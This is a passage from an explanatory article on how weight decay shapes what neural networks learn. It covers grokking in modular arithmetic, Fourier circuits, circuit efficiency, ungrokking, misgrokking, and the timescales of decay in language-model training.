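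Increasing σ to 8 weakened this preference in networks with tanh activations. The simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function, but this was no longer enough to offset the greater number of complex functions. After training on 64 of the 128 inputs, networks with σ = 8 made more errors on the other 64 than networks with σ = 1 when the true function was simple. Both did poorly when it was very complex. The compression method can miss regularities, so it would rate a function with irregular-looking outputs as complex even if a short program could produce them.

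The two results don't conflict, because Mingard and colleagues studied networks of fixed size that always give an answer, while Musat asked about unlimited networks that may never produce one. More importantly, Mingard and colleagues found that random draws favor simple functions because many weight settings compute them, not because the norms are small. Changing σ barely affected this preference in ReLU networks. If a ReLU network has no bias terms, multiplying all its weights by the same positive number never changes its predicted class. Weight decay's preference, by contrast, depends on the smallest norm each function needs.

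Mingard and colleagues found that training produced each function about as often as randomly drawn parameters that fit the data would, in line with earlier evidence from *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020). They recorded each function when the network first fit its training data perfectly, before a small weight decay would have had time to move the network along the zero-loss set.

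## How weight decay replaces memorization with a general rule

Training can continue long after a network first fits its data, and the function the network computes can change completely in that time. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) reported striking cases in *Grokking*. They trained small transformers to fill in the tables of operations such as addition and division modulo 97. Each number appeared as a separate symbol, so the input carried no information about the numbers' size or order. In the best-known run, they trained the network on half of the division table. Training accuracy was nearly perfect in under 1,000 steps, but accuracy on the other half barely improved until step 100,000 and approached 100% only near step 1,000,000. They called this late rise grokking.

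That run used no weight decay, but in a comparison of training methods, weight decay helped more than any other method tested. For combining permutations of five objects, it more than halved the number of examples needed, compared with most alternatives. When the training data made up 25–30% of the permutation table, removing 1% of the table from it lengthened the median time to generalization by 40–50%. For some operations, such as x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the networks only memorized the training data, even when it made up 95% of the table.

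### Addition on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what one such network had learned. They trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs (about 3,830) as the training set. The optimizer was AdamW (Adam with decoupled weight decay), with learning rate η = 0.001 and weight decay λ = 1. Test accuracy rose to nearly 100% after about 10,000 steps.

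The network places each number on a circle and adds by rotating. In addition modulo 7, for example, each unit could be a seventh of a turn. Adding 3 and 5 then means turning by three sevenths and then by five sevenths. The total is one full turn and one seventh, which is the position of the right answer, 1.

In the network, a number a becomes the pair of coordinates cos(va) and sin(va), where v = 2πk/p, p is the modulus and the whole number k is the frequency. The middle layers multiply coordinates of the two inputs to obtain

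cos(v(a + b)) = cos(va)cos(vb) − sin(va)sin(vb)

and the corresponding sine. From these, the output layer gives each possible answer c the score cos(v(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. With k = 2 or 3, each unit modulo 7 is two or three sevenths of a turn. The scores for 3 + 5 are then:

| Answer | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
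| 0 or 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 3 or 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 4 or 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |

With k = 1 alone, the closest wrong answers score only 0.38 less than the right one. Adding the waves for all three frequencies widens the gap to 3.5, because they peak together only at the right answer.

The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With frequency 14 alone, an answer that is off by 8 would score 0.998, almost as high as the right answer's 1, but with frequency 35 alone it would score −0.990. When all five frequencies have equal weight, that wrong answer scores about 1.4 and the right one scores 5.

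A weighted sum of these five waves accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's output scores. Removing the five frequencies made the network worse than guessing, while removing everything else reduced its test loss by 70%. Four networks trained from other random seeds used the same method, each with its own set of three or four frequencies.

### Memorization, circuit formation and cleanup

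Because Nanda and colleagues knew the final circuit, they could look for it earlier in training. They computed a restricted loss by keeping only the five key frequencies in the network's outputs, so this loss falls as the general circuit improves. They also computed an excluded loss by removing those frequencies and testing the network on its training data. This loss stays low while memorization alone can produce the right answers.

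Up to about step 1,400, the network memorized. The training loss and the excluded loss fell together, and the key frequencies played no part.

The general circuit formed between steps 1,400 and 9,400. The excluded loss rose, which means the network relied less and less on memorization for its training answers. The restricted loss and the parameter norm began to fall, while the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat.

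Between steps 9,400 and 14,000, in a stage Nanda and colleagues call cleanup, the network shed its memorizing weights. The weight norm and the test loss both dropped sharply. Test accuracy rose suddenly at this stage, after the general circuit had already formed, because until then the memorizing weights had been adding wrong scores on unseen pairs.

Most of the delay before generalization here is the time it takes to build the new circuit. It can't be the time that decay needs to erase the starting weights, as it is in linear models. With η = 0.001 and λ = 1, a weight with no effect on the training loss shrinks by a factor of e every 1,000 steps, so by step 9,400 it is below a ten-thousandth of its starting value.

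Weight decay appears to drive the process, since the weight norm fell during both circuit formation and cleanup. When Nanda and colleagues trained without weight decay or any other regularization, the network never generalized and the excluded loss never rose, so there was no sign of a general circuit. They also saw no grokking when they penalized the absolute values of the weights, at any of three strengths. They suspect that this penalty concentrates the computation in a few neurons, while the circular method needs many.

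### Circuit efficiency

Nanda and colleagues explained only informally why the general circuit replaces memorization. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) developed their explanation into a theory with testable predictions. In this theory, a circuit is a part of the network that carries out one identifiable computation from input to output. Its efficiency is how large an output score it produces for a given parameter norm.

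With cross-entropy loss and weight decay, a circuit that classifies every training example correctly settles at the strength where the gain from larger scores balances the penalty on larger weights. An efficient circuit gains more score from each unit of norm, so it settles at a higher strength. If two circuits both fit the training data, training can keep lowering the penalized loss by strengthening the efficient circuit and weakening the other, although accuracy is already perfect. (The two-phase theorem of Boursier and colleagues describes a similar late movement toward smaller norm for losses that allow an exact fit.)

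According to Varma and colleagues, this produces grokking under three conditions. The task must have a general circuit as well as a memorizing one, the general circuit must be more efficient, and it must be slower to learn.

### A simulation with two circuits

To check that these conditions are sufficient, Varma and colleagues built a model in which each circuit is a fixed lookup table with an adjustable strength. The general table has strength g, the memorizing table has strength m, and each chooses among 113 possible answers. On a training example, both tables choose the right answer, which gets the score g + m. On a test example, the general table chooses the right answer, which gets g, and the memorizing table chooses a wrong answer, which gets m. The model therefore gets test examples right only if g is larger than m.

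Each table's strength is the product of two trainable weights. One starts at zero, and the other starts at 0.005 for the general table and at 1 for the memorizing table. The gradient for each weight is proportional to the other weight, so the weight that starts at zero initially grows 200 times more slowly for the general table. It is then multiplied by a weight that is also 200 times smaller, so the general table's strength initially grows 40,000 times more slowly.

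The norm of a table with strength g is

g^(1/κ) P,

where P is the norm that the table needs at strength 1, and κ stands for the depth of the network. Varma and colleagues used κ = 1.2, with P = 1 for the general table and P = 2 for the memorizing table. A smaller P means higher efficiency.

With these settings, the model memorized first. The general table began to grow noticeably around step 2,500 and then took over, so the test loss fell late while the total norm decreased. Raising P for the general table from 1 to 4 made it the less efficient of the two, and it never grew, so the test loss stayed high. When both tables started at the same speed, the test loss fell at the same time as the training loss. Training could not have lowered the test loss in any of these runs without a table that gives right answers on new examples.

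A short calculation gives the final balance. The training loss depends only on the sum g + m, so the penalty alone determines how training divides that sum between the tables. If κ is less than 2, the best strengths are proportional to

P^(−2κ/(2 − κ)).

For κ = 1.2 the exponent is −3, so the general table, which needs half the norm, ends up eight times as strong as the memorizing one. If κ is 2 or more, only the more efficient table remains. For the same reason, when each coefficient is a product of several weights, weight decay favors solutions with few nonzero coefficients.

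The simulation assumes the differences in efficiency and speed, so it can't show that real networks have them.

### The critical dataset size

Varma and colleagues explain the difference in efficiency in terms of the number of training examples, D. Suppose a network has trained with weight decay on D examples and then gets one more. On average, the new solution can't be more efficient than the old one. If it were, it would have had a lower penalized loss on the original D examples too, and training should have found it already.

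Adding a training example lowers efficiency only if the network predicts that example incorrectly, because correcting the prediction takes additional norm. A general circuit predicts every new example correctly, so its efficiency does not depend on the training set size D, while a memorizing circuit gets nearly every new example wrong and becomes less efficient as D grows.

Let P_G be the norm that the general circuit needs to produce a given score on the training examples, and P_M(D) the norm that memorization needs to produce the same score. P_G is constant and P_M(D) increases. For a handful of examples, memorization should be cheaper, so the two norms should be equal at some critical dataset size D_crit:

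P_M(D_crit) = P_G.

Suppose, for illustration, that the general circuit needs a squared norm of 20 and that memorization needs 0.01 per example. The two need the same norm at 2,000 examples, which is the critical size. With 1,000 examples, memorization needs a squared norm of only 10, so weight decay favors it, but with 4,000 examples it needs 40. If a task has few possible inputs, even the full set of them may be smaller than the critical size.

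At equal scores, the two circuits have the same training loss, and their penalties are (λ/2)P_G² and (λ/2)P_M(D)². Changing the strength of decay, λ, multiplies both penalties by the same factor, so it affects how fast the network changes but not which circuit has the smaller penalty. This assumes that the norms of both circuits grow with their scores in the same way. If they didn't, λ could affect the ranking, because it influences how large the scores become.

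One result from Nanda and colleagues seems to conflict with this prediction. When they trained networks on 30% of the pairs for addition modulo 53, only about 840 examples, the networks did not generalize with λ = 1 but did with λ = 5. They suggest that so few examples can be memorized with small weights, so only strong decay favors the general rule. According to the theory of Varma and colleagues, stronger decay could only have made the networks reach a rule they already favored sooner. It is hard to tell which explanation is right from runs of limited length, because a network that hasn't generalized may still do so later. With 20% of the pairs modulo 113, about 2,550 examples, the networks of Nanda and colleagues had not generalized after 40,000 steps, but Varma and colleagues saw networks generalize from fewer examples after millions of steps.

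### Tests on addition modulo 113

Varma and colleagues tested their predictions with one-layer transformers trained with AdamW, mostly on addition modulo 113. To measure how efficient memorization is, they trained networks on random labels, which can only be memorized. To measure how efficient the general circuit is, they trained networks on large datasets and kept those whose output scores came almost entirely from the waves that Nanda and colleagues had identified. They varied the weight decay, the random seed and the number of examples.

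As predicted, memorizing networks needed a larger norm to reach a given score when there were more examples, while the norm that general networks needed didn't change. But the norm also varied greatly with the random seed. It varied much more among memorizing networks than among general ones, and the best memorizing networks were more efficient than some general networks. Even among general networks, the relation between norm and score was visible only when comparing runs with the same seed. Varma and colleagues suspect that some sets of key frequencies are more efficient than others and that the random start determines which set a network uses.

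In the second test, Varma and colleagues trained networks on all 12,769 pairs until they had learned the rule and test accuracy was perfect, then continued training them on a small subset. The rule still fit every remaining example, but if the subset was small enough, the networks went back to memorizing and their test accuracy fell to nearly zero. The drop was abrupt and came at nearly the same subset size for different strengths of decay. Varma and colleagues call this ungrokking. They also found it on nine other tasks, and in most of them the transition again didn't depend on the strength of decay.

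Ungrokking is the most persuasive of these results. If a network grokked only by searching at random until it found the general rule, that would not explain why it later abandons a rule that still fits all the data. Networks often forget old skills when they learn from new examples, but that can't explain ungrokking either, because the researchers only removed examples.

Near the critical size, the two circuits should be about equally efficient. In the theory, as in the simulation, one circuit may then take over completely, or the network may keep a mixture of both and get only some test examples right. Varma and colleagues call this partial generalization semi-grokking. To look for it, they trained 10 networks at each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050. At least 6 of the 200 runs clearly ended in this state, including one with a test accuracy of 83%.

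Many other runs stayed at intermediate accuracy for millions of steps before they generalized fully. One network trained on 1,532 examples reached a test accuracy of about 55% after 8 million steps and stayed there for another 10 million. Its norm then dropped suddenly, and its accuracy rose to 100%. Varma and colleagues suggest that the network had learned a more efficient version of the general circuit. Only six of 200 runs showed semi-grokking, but they expected it to be hard to find, because accuracy changes sharply with the balance between the circuits and each seed has a slightly different critical dataset size.

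The critical dataset size, which Varma and colleagues call "an oversimplified concept," also depends on where training starts. Networks that had already learned the rule fell to a test accuracy of about 70% with 800 to 1,000 examples, but a network that started from random weights needed about 2,000 to reach the same accuracy. For small datasets, starting from the general solution also led to a lower final training loss than starting from random weights. Training from random weights therefore doesn't reliably find the best solution, just as weight decay can get stuck at a local minimum of the norm.

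*Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (2024) also reports semi-grokking and finds that the critical dataset size depends on the network's width, with wider networks needing fewer examples to generalize. For a transformer with a hidden size of 64, the critical size was about 3,000 examples, and partial generalization occurred between 2,000 and 3,000. The dependence on width is compatible with the theory, since the norm a function requires depends on the architecture.

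### Fourier features from the largest margin

Efficiency explains why a general circuit can replace memorization, but not why that circuit consists of rotations on a circle. In *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) derived these rotations by starting from Wei and colleagues' theorem about vanishing weight decay and asking which weights achieve the largest normalized margin for modular addition.

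Their networks have one hidden layer with squares as the activation function. A hidden unit contributes

(u_a + v_b)² w_c

to the score of answer c for the inputs a and b, where u, v and w are lists of p weights. Any such list is a sum of waves of different frequencies. Morwani and colleagues show that a unit's average contribution to the margin, over all pairs and all wrong answers, is proportional to

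Σ_j û(j) v̂(j) ŵ(−j),

where û(j) is the strength of frequency j in the list u, and likewise for v and w. (The strengths are complex numbers, and −j stands for the same wave as j with its phase reversed.)

Each term is a product of three strengths, so a unit gets a larger total from the same squared norm by using a single frequency. If it divides its squared norm equally between two frequencies, each strength falls by a factor of √2 and each product by a factor of 2√2. The two products add up to 71% of what a single frequency would give.

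The normalized margin of the whole network depends on the closest wrong answer, which favors using many frequencies across the units. In the table for addition modulo 7, putting all the strength into one frequency leaves the closest wrong answer 0.38 below the right one. Dividing the same total strength equally among three frequencies leaves every wrong answer about 1.17 below it.

Morwani and colleagues prove that with at least 4(p − 1) hidden units, every network with the largest margin has exactly this form. Each unit uses a single frequency, and together the units use all (p − 1)/2 of them. Other weights also add every pair correctly, but with a smaller margin. In experiments, networks with the squared activation approached the predicted margin, and nearly all of each unit's strength was in one frequency. In ReLU networks with ordinary weight decay, typically about 90% of the squared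 strength of a unit's input weights was in one frequency.

The same method applies to other tasks. When the answer depends on whether an even or odd number of certain bits are on, the units of a largest-margin network give zero weight to all the other bits. When the task is to combine permutations, each unit uses only one of the basic matrix representations of the permutations, which are the counterparts of the frequencies in addition.

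The theorem uses a different norm from weight decay, summing the cubes of the units' norms instead of their squares. It also assumes that the training set contains every possible pair, which leaves no unseen examples on which memorization could fail. The theorem therefore explains the form of the general circuit, but the efficiency argument is still needed to explain why that circuit replaces memorization when the dataset is partial. Nanda and colleagues' transformers also used only a few frequencies rather than all of them.

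### How training reaches the general circuit

Training is not guaranteed to find the weights with the largest margin. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines how two-layer networks change during training. At the start, every hidden unit contains a random mixture of frequencies. The paper proves that, with the squared activation and small starting weights, these frequencies compete within each unit. The winner is the one that combines a large starting strength with well-aligned input and output waves. In a ReLU network with 512 hidden units, trained on all pairs modulo 23, the units together covered all 11 frequencies.

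He and colleagues found that this competition is imperfect when the network trains on only part of the data, so the network memorizes with units that still contain several frequencies. Weight decay then removes the weaker frequencies in two further stages, and the network generalizes. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that such analyses assume waves are the right description of the weights, and tries instead to derive the waves from statistics of the training data.

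In *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) found that a network can learn to generalize while its training loss stays almost constant. In 20 runs on addition modulo 31, they chose in advance to examine steps 4,500 to 12,000. Over those steps, the training loss varied by less than 8% and every training answer stayed correct, while accuracy on unseen pairs rose from zero to above 90%. At intervals, they also fitted a new output layer to the training data, without adding it to the network. With this layer, the hidden features supported 90% accuracy more than 3,000 steps before the network itself reached it. This agrees with the finding that the general circuit forms before test accuracy improves. Their optimizer takes steps of fixed length even when the gradient is tiny, so the timing may differ with ordinary training.

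*Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) finds that in all 14 runs with a clear delay between memorization and generalization, the parameter norm was lower when the network generalized than when it had first memorized the data. The norm at memorization didn't predict how long generalization would take, but the rate at which the norm fell did. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) finds that, for a given architecture, task and decay strength λ, grokking happens within a few percent of the same norm. However, that norm was about 49 at λ = 3, 55 at λ = 1 and 63 at λ = 0.3, so there is no single threshold below which a network generalizes. A falling norm is consistent with the efficiency account, but also with almost any other account in which decay drives the change.

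### Tasks with many circuits

Modular addition is an unusually simple case. Varma and colleagues say their explanation requires two distinct groups of circuits with nothing in between. One group generalizes, is efficient and is learned slowly, while the other memorizes, is inefficient and is learned quickly. A language model needs separate circuits for spelling, grammar, arithmetic and much else, and these probably differ widely in efficiency and in how fast they are learned. None of them fits all the training data by itself, so their norms can't be compared at equal performance, and efficiency is no longer well defined. Varma and colleagues still expect the general idea to apply, and suggest it may explain why weight decay helps preserve in-context learning, the ability to pick up a pattern from the prompt.

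They also note that a small norm isn't the only constraint on a network. For example, circuits share limited space in the activations and can interfere with one another. A circuit that adds little to the norm might still take up a lot of that space or interfere with other circuits.

The most serious gap they acknowledge is that grokking can occur without weight decay. They suspect that gradient descent has a similar bias, which adds to the effect of decay. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) disputes that generalization requires a falling weight norm at all.

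*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of neural networks, nevertheless credits the efficiency account with predicting ungrokking and semi-grokking before anyone had observed them. It also describes grokking as the most complete demonstration of how to track a circuit as it forms. Researchers usually have to identify the finished circuit before they can look for it in earlier versions of the network. For modular addition, this took considerable manual work, and Nanda and colleagues could not predict when the network would generalize.

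## When generalization arrives without weight decay or is lost because of it

Varma and colleagues conceded that networks can grok without weight decay. If so, a falling parameter norm can't be the only cause of the switch from memorization to a general rule, and it may not be a cause at all.

### Grokking while the norm rises

In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) trained a two-layer network on 90% of the pairs for addition modulo 23, using plain gradient descent, squared loss and no weight decay. The test loss fell long after the training loss did, and the norm of the weights rose during training.

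They explain the delay by how fast the network's features change. In lazy training, the features barely move, so the network behaves like a linear model on its random initial features. In rich training, the features adapt to the task. A network groks when it first fits the data with unsuitable initial features and adapts them only later. The dataset must be small enough for the initial features to fit it without generalizing, but large enough for adapted features to generalize.

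Kumar and colleagues analyzed a task with D inputs where the target is the square of a weighted sum of those inputs. The initial features represent linear functions well and quadratic ones poorly, so a lazy network needs on the order of D² examples, while a network that learns features needs only on the order of D. When the training set is between these sizes, the network first adds a useless linear function to its fit, which raises the test loss. It then aligns its hidden units with the target's weighted sum, and the test loss falls.

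Multiplying the network's output by a large constant makes training lazier, because tiny changes in the weights can then fit the data. Using the same starting weights, Kumar and colleagues found that raising this constant increased the delay in generalization and lowering it eliminated grokking. The constant had the same effect on the one-layer transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied.

*When Data Falls Short* reports similar runs with the Adam optimizer and no decay, in which networks learned modular addition and subtraction while their weight norm rose continuously. Grokking therefore doesn't require a falling norm. Decay may still matter when it is used, and Kumar and colleagues suggest that it could push networks out of lazy training. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* accepts such counterexamples and limits its claim to networks in which the norm sets the size of the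 outputs. This overlaps with the lazy-training explanation, because multiplying all the weights of a two-layer homogeneous network by 10 multiplies its output by 100, which also makes training lazier.

### Rounding errors in the softmax

Networks trained with cross-entropy often fail to grok without weight decay. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) traced this failure to rounding errors. Cross-entropy with many classes uses the softmax function, which turns the scores z₁, z₂, … into probabilities exp(zᵢ)/Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). The common 32-bit number format keeps only 24 binary digits, so once the right answer's score exceeds every other score by about 17, the other exponentials are too small to change the sum. The computed probability is then exactly 1, the loss is exactly 0, and the gradient for the right answer vanishes. Prieto and colleagues call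 this softmax collapse.

Networks with two hidden layers were trained on addition modulo 113 without weight decay. With 40% of the pairs for training, collapse came before test accuracy had improved at all. With somewhat more data, test accuracy rose until collapse set in. In 64-bit arithmetic, which tolerates a score gap of about 37, collapse came later and accuracy rose further.

Prieto and colleagues then replaced exp(z) in the softmax with a function that grows more slowly, z + 1 for positive scores and 1/(1 − z) for negative ones. With this change, the network generalized from 40% of the pairs without regularization, and its norm increased substantially.

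The scores become so large because, after a perfect fit, the gradient mostly scales up the existing weights, which changes no predicted answer. Prieto and colleagues removed that part of the gradient g by using

g − (w·g/‖w‖²)w

in its place. With plain gradient steps, one network reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps. Each of these steps is perpendicular to the weights and so can't reduce the norm.

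On this account, weight decay helps because it counteracts the growth of the scores. It is less necessary with squared loss, which increases when the scores are too large. However, Prieto and colleagues found that networks with more than one hidden layer failed to generalize without weight decay even with squared loss, so softmax collapse can't be the whole explanation.

### A general rule that needs a larger norm

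Gning and Dohmatob proved that grokking can occur without weight decay in their model, where the inputs have many noise features and one core feature equal to the label times a small number ε. When there are fewer noise features than training examples, the noise features can't fit the labels exactly. The remaining error slowly increases the model's reliance on the core feature, over a time of order 1/(εq), where q is the fraction of the labels' variance that the noise features leave unexplained.

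With 400 examples and 360 noise features, q is about 0.1. A model that uses only the noise features then classifies nearly all training examples correctly with a squared norm of about 9. With ε = 0.01, the general solution has a squared norm of 200, so the norm has to rise before the model can generalize.

Decay works against this. Let θ be the part of the output that comes from the core feature, as a fraction of the label. Without decay, θ approaches 1, but with decay it approaches

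1 − λ/(εq),

or zero if this is negative. A test accuracy of 95% requires θ to be at least 0.83, so any λ above about 0.00017 rules it out. In the experiments, λ = 0.001 did prevent the model from reaching 95%.

This result is compatible with the idea that decay favors efficient circuits, because the general solution is less efficient here. It doesn't involve a choice among perfect fits, since only one function fits all the labels exactly. The delay occurs because the core feature is weak, whereas the delay that Boursier and colleagues describe comes from slow movement along the zero-loss set.

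### Experiments that set the norm

In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) proposed that networks generalize best within a narrow range of weight norms, which they call the Goldilocks zone. Networks with smaller norms can't fit the training data, while many solutions with larger norms fit it without generalizing. A network that starts with large weights can therefore memorize the training data first and generalize only after weight decay has brought its norm into the zone. To test this, they increased the starting weights, which produced grokking on tasks that don't normally show it, including handwritten digit recognition.

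This was an intervention, but it didn't isolate the norm, because larger starting weights also make training lazier. Kumar and colleagues eliminated grokking in the digit experiment by lowering the output scale without changing the starting norm. Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, raise a more basic objection. A homogeneous network can represent the same classifiers at any norm, so the norm alone can't explain why some networks generalize.

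Other evidence for a critical norm is only correlational. For example, *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) found that five networks of the same width had similar norms when they generalized, with a spread of about 15%. The norms could be similar even if something else caused the networks to generalize.

In a direct test reported in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, researchers rescaled the weights after every step to hold the norm constant. Networks learned modular addition at every norm in the main range, from 15% below to 15% above the norm at which they usually generalize, but raising the norm by 10% roughly doubled the time they needed. A single rescaling had little effect because training soon restored the usual norm.

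Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) report a stricter result in *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay*. They froze the norm of three transformers at the moment of memorization and switched off decay in three others. None of the six generalized, while all three untouched networks did. The frozen networks may just have needed more time, because the norm at memorization was about 109 and the untouched networks generalized at about 48. The weights of the six had turned only about 12 degrees since memorization, compared with about 47 degrees in networks that generalized. Shrinking all the weights by the same factor doesn't turn them, and a single 10% reduction of this kind barely changed the delay before generalization.

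Holding the norm high also raises the scores. In *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?*, Truong (2026) separated the two effects. With cross-entropy, a norm 15% above the usual value made generalization take 3.4 times as long. When Truong divided the scores by a constant to restore their usual size before computing the loss, 83% to 89% of the extra delay disappeared, although the norm was still high. This supports Prieto and colleagues' explanation that large scores slow learning. With squared loss, the higher norm made training only 1.7 to 1.9 times as long, and the size of the scores did not account for the increase.

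*What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) offers another explanation, that smaller weights help because each training step changes them by a larger fraction. This probably explains little of the delay in Truong's cross-entropy experiment. Adam's step length hardly depends on the overall size of the gradient, so dividing the scores barely changed the step size relative to the weights.

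A network also needs the right features. In *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay* (2026), an extra training signal about the task's structure raised the norm from about 50 to between 105 and 150. Some runs with this signal stalled, but the fastest generalized 2.75 times as quickly as the same network without it. When the researchers imposed the same norms on 15 networks without the signal, none generalized.

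### Changing decay for a short time

Lin and Wang (2026), in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, changed weight decay instead of the weight norm. They saved networks at many points between memorization and generalization, briefly raised or lowered λ, and then restored it. They compared about 239,000 of these branches with 70 undisturbed runs on three tasks.

Early in the plateau, changing the decay could speed up or delay generalization, with no consistent relation to the direction or size of the change. Later, stronger decay reliably sped up generalization and weaker decay delayed it. In the main task, judging whether two whole numbers have the same parity, the norm of networks whose decay was left unchanged stayed within about 4% of its value at memorization throughout the plateau. A drop in total norm therefore explains little of the change in how networks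 responded to decay.

Lin and Wang also examined whether changes in decay affected which solution training reached. They measured the test loss along a straight line between the weights of a network whose decay had been changed and those of one whose decay had not. A region of high loss often separated the two networks when the change came early, but there was almost none when it came late. In these tasks, late changes mainly affected when the network generalized, while early ones could also lead it to a different solution.

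### Too little and too much decay

Several 2026 studies measured how much weight decay networks need to generalize. Verma (2026), in *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers*, trained transformers with 0.8 million to 85 million weights on modular arithmetic. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) reports ten runs at each of eight decay strengths for arithmetic modulo 97. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) covers a network of about 12,000 weights that learned addition modulo 10.

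| Study | Too little decay | Decay that works | Too much decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verma | Below about 0.016, few runs generalize | From 0.1 to 2, nearly all do | At 10, training collapses |
| *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* | At 0.01 or less, 0 of 10 | From 0.1 to 1, 10 of 10 | At 2, 3 of 10; at 5, none |
| *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* | At 0, 20%; at 0.01, 27% | At 0.1, 90% | At 1, none |

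Within the working range, raising λ from 0.1 to 2 cut the time to generalization in Verma's transformers from 1,090 passes through the data to 83. The lower limits may be too high, because a network with weak decay may generalize after the experiment ends. Verma's threshold of 0.016 applies to a fixed length of training. The thresholds for three other architectures ranged from 0.014 to 0.051. If strong decay stops the necessary features from growing, as Pracher and colleagues theorize, longer training would not remove the upper limits.

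Decay may also help a network keep a rule it has learned. In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026), a network without decay generalized while its norm rose, but its test accuracy later collapsed. With λ = 0.01, the same network settled at a stable accuracy. However, 4 of Verma's 20 longest runs lost the rule despite decay of 0.1 or more.

### From an early fit to a low-norm fit

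Lyu and colleagues proved that large starting weights and small weight decay can produce a sudden switch between two solutions. They studied smooth homogeneous networks trained by gradient flow from starting weights c·w₀, where c is large and the network with weights w₀ outputs zero on every input.

At first, decay shrinks the weights while their direction hardly changes, so at time t they are close to m·w₀, with

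m = c·exp(−λt).

Because the network is homogeneous, a large m magnifies the effect of any change of direction. For a two-layer network with c = 100, the factor is m², which starts at 10,000, so a change of direction of order 1/10,000 is enough to fit the data and the features barely change. The network acts as a linear model on its initial features and converges to that model's minimum-norm or largest-margin solution.

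This stops working when m falls to about 1, at time

t ≈ (log c)/λ.

With c = 100 and λ = 0.001, that is about 4,600. After that, the network has to change direction substantially to keep fitting the data. It soon comes close to a stationary point of the norm among solutions that fit the data (or, for classifiers, have a margin of at least 1). For very large c, this takes little time compared with the wait before it, so the switch is sharp. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the network reaches the smallest norm overall.

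Experiments on addition modulo 97 agreed with the theory. A two-layer ReLU network trained on 40% of the pairs fit them within a million steps but generalized only after about ten times as many. Larger starting weights delayed the switch to generalization. Stronger decay made it happen sooner, until the decay was too strong for the network to fit the data. Without decay, the network still generalized eventually, but gradually, which is possible because a classifier's margin can keep growing.

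### Data on which the late solution is worse

Lyu and colleagues used a simple network to show that the switch can also do harm. The network computes a weighted sum of its inputs, where each coefficient is u² − v² for two trainable weights u and v. All the weights start at the same large value, so every coefficient starts at zero.

During the early phase, each coefficient behaves like a single weight, and training finds the classifier with the largest margin for a given sum of squared coefficients. This classifier typically uses many inputs. Later, weight decay penalizes the absolute value of each coefficient, as it does for a product of two weights, so it favors a large margin with few nonzero coefficients.

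In one experiment, every example had 100,000 inputs, each +1 or −1, and only three of them determined the label. The early solution fit the 256 training examples but failed on new ones. After the switch to the late solution, test accuracy rose to 100%, because that solution's bias toward few coefficients matched the true rule.

In a second experiment, Lyu and colleagues moved the two classes 25 apart along a random direction in the input space, added random noise of size 1 to each input, and trained on 32 examples. This spreads the evidence about the class thinly over all the inputs. With 10,000 inputs, a typical one would identify the class only about 55% of the time, while the right weighted sum of them all would almost always identify it.

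The early solution used this spread-out evidence and reached 100% accuracy on both the training and the test data. Decay then moved the network to a solution that relied on fewer inputs, some of which matched the 32 labels largely by chance. Training accuracy stayed at 100%, but test accuracy fell to nearly 50%, no better than guessing. Lyu and colleagues call this misgrokking. The first experiment used the same network structure and also used small decay, but its true rule depended on only three inputs, while the rule here combined all of them.

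The low-norm solution can also be wrong because too many of its weights are nonzero. *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025) studies the recovery of a list of numbers that are mostly zero, with one trainable weight for each number. When the weights started large, weight decay produced a sudden drop in error, but the network never found the true list. Decay shrank the weights without reducing how many were nonzero.

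In these experiments, weight decay selects low-norm solutions, and within a suitable range it often makes the network switch to them sooner. Whether the new solution is better depends on whether the true rule needs a smaller norm than the alternatives in the given architecture. Perfect training accuracy and a falling norm don't show that the new solution is better, since the network that misgrokked had both.

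## How much weight decay does in real training runs

The networks that replaced memorization with a general rule were trained for many passes over a small dataset, often with λ = 1. Developers of language models usually set λ to about 0.1, train the model on most of its text only once or a few times, and then fine-tune it briefly on other data. Whether weight decay can select among solutions in these runs depends first on how far it can shrink a weight in the steps available.

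### The time available

Each step multiplies a weight that the training loss doesn't affect by 1 − ηλ. After T steps, the remaining fraction of the weight is

(1 − ηλ)^T ≈ exp(−ηλT),

the same law that governs the null space in linear models. If the learning rate changes during training, the sum of the learning rates over all steps replaces ηT. Two illustrative runs show how widely the exponent can vary:

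| | Pretraining | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate η | 0.0003 | 0.00001 |
| Weight decay λ | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Steps T | 500,000 | 1,000 |
| Exponent ηλT | 15 | 0.001 |
| Remaining fraction of an unopposed weight | 0.00003% | 99.9% |

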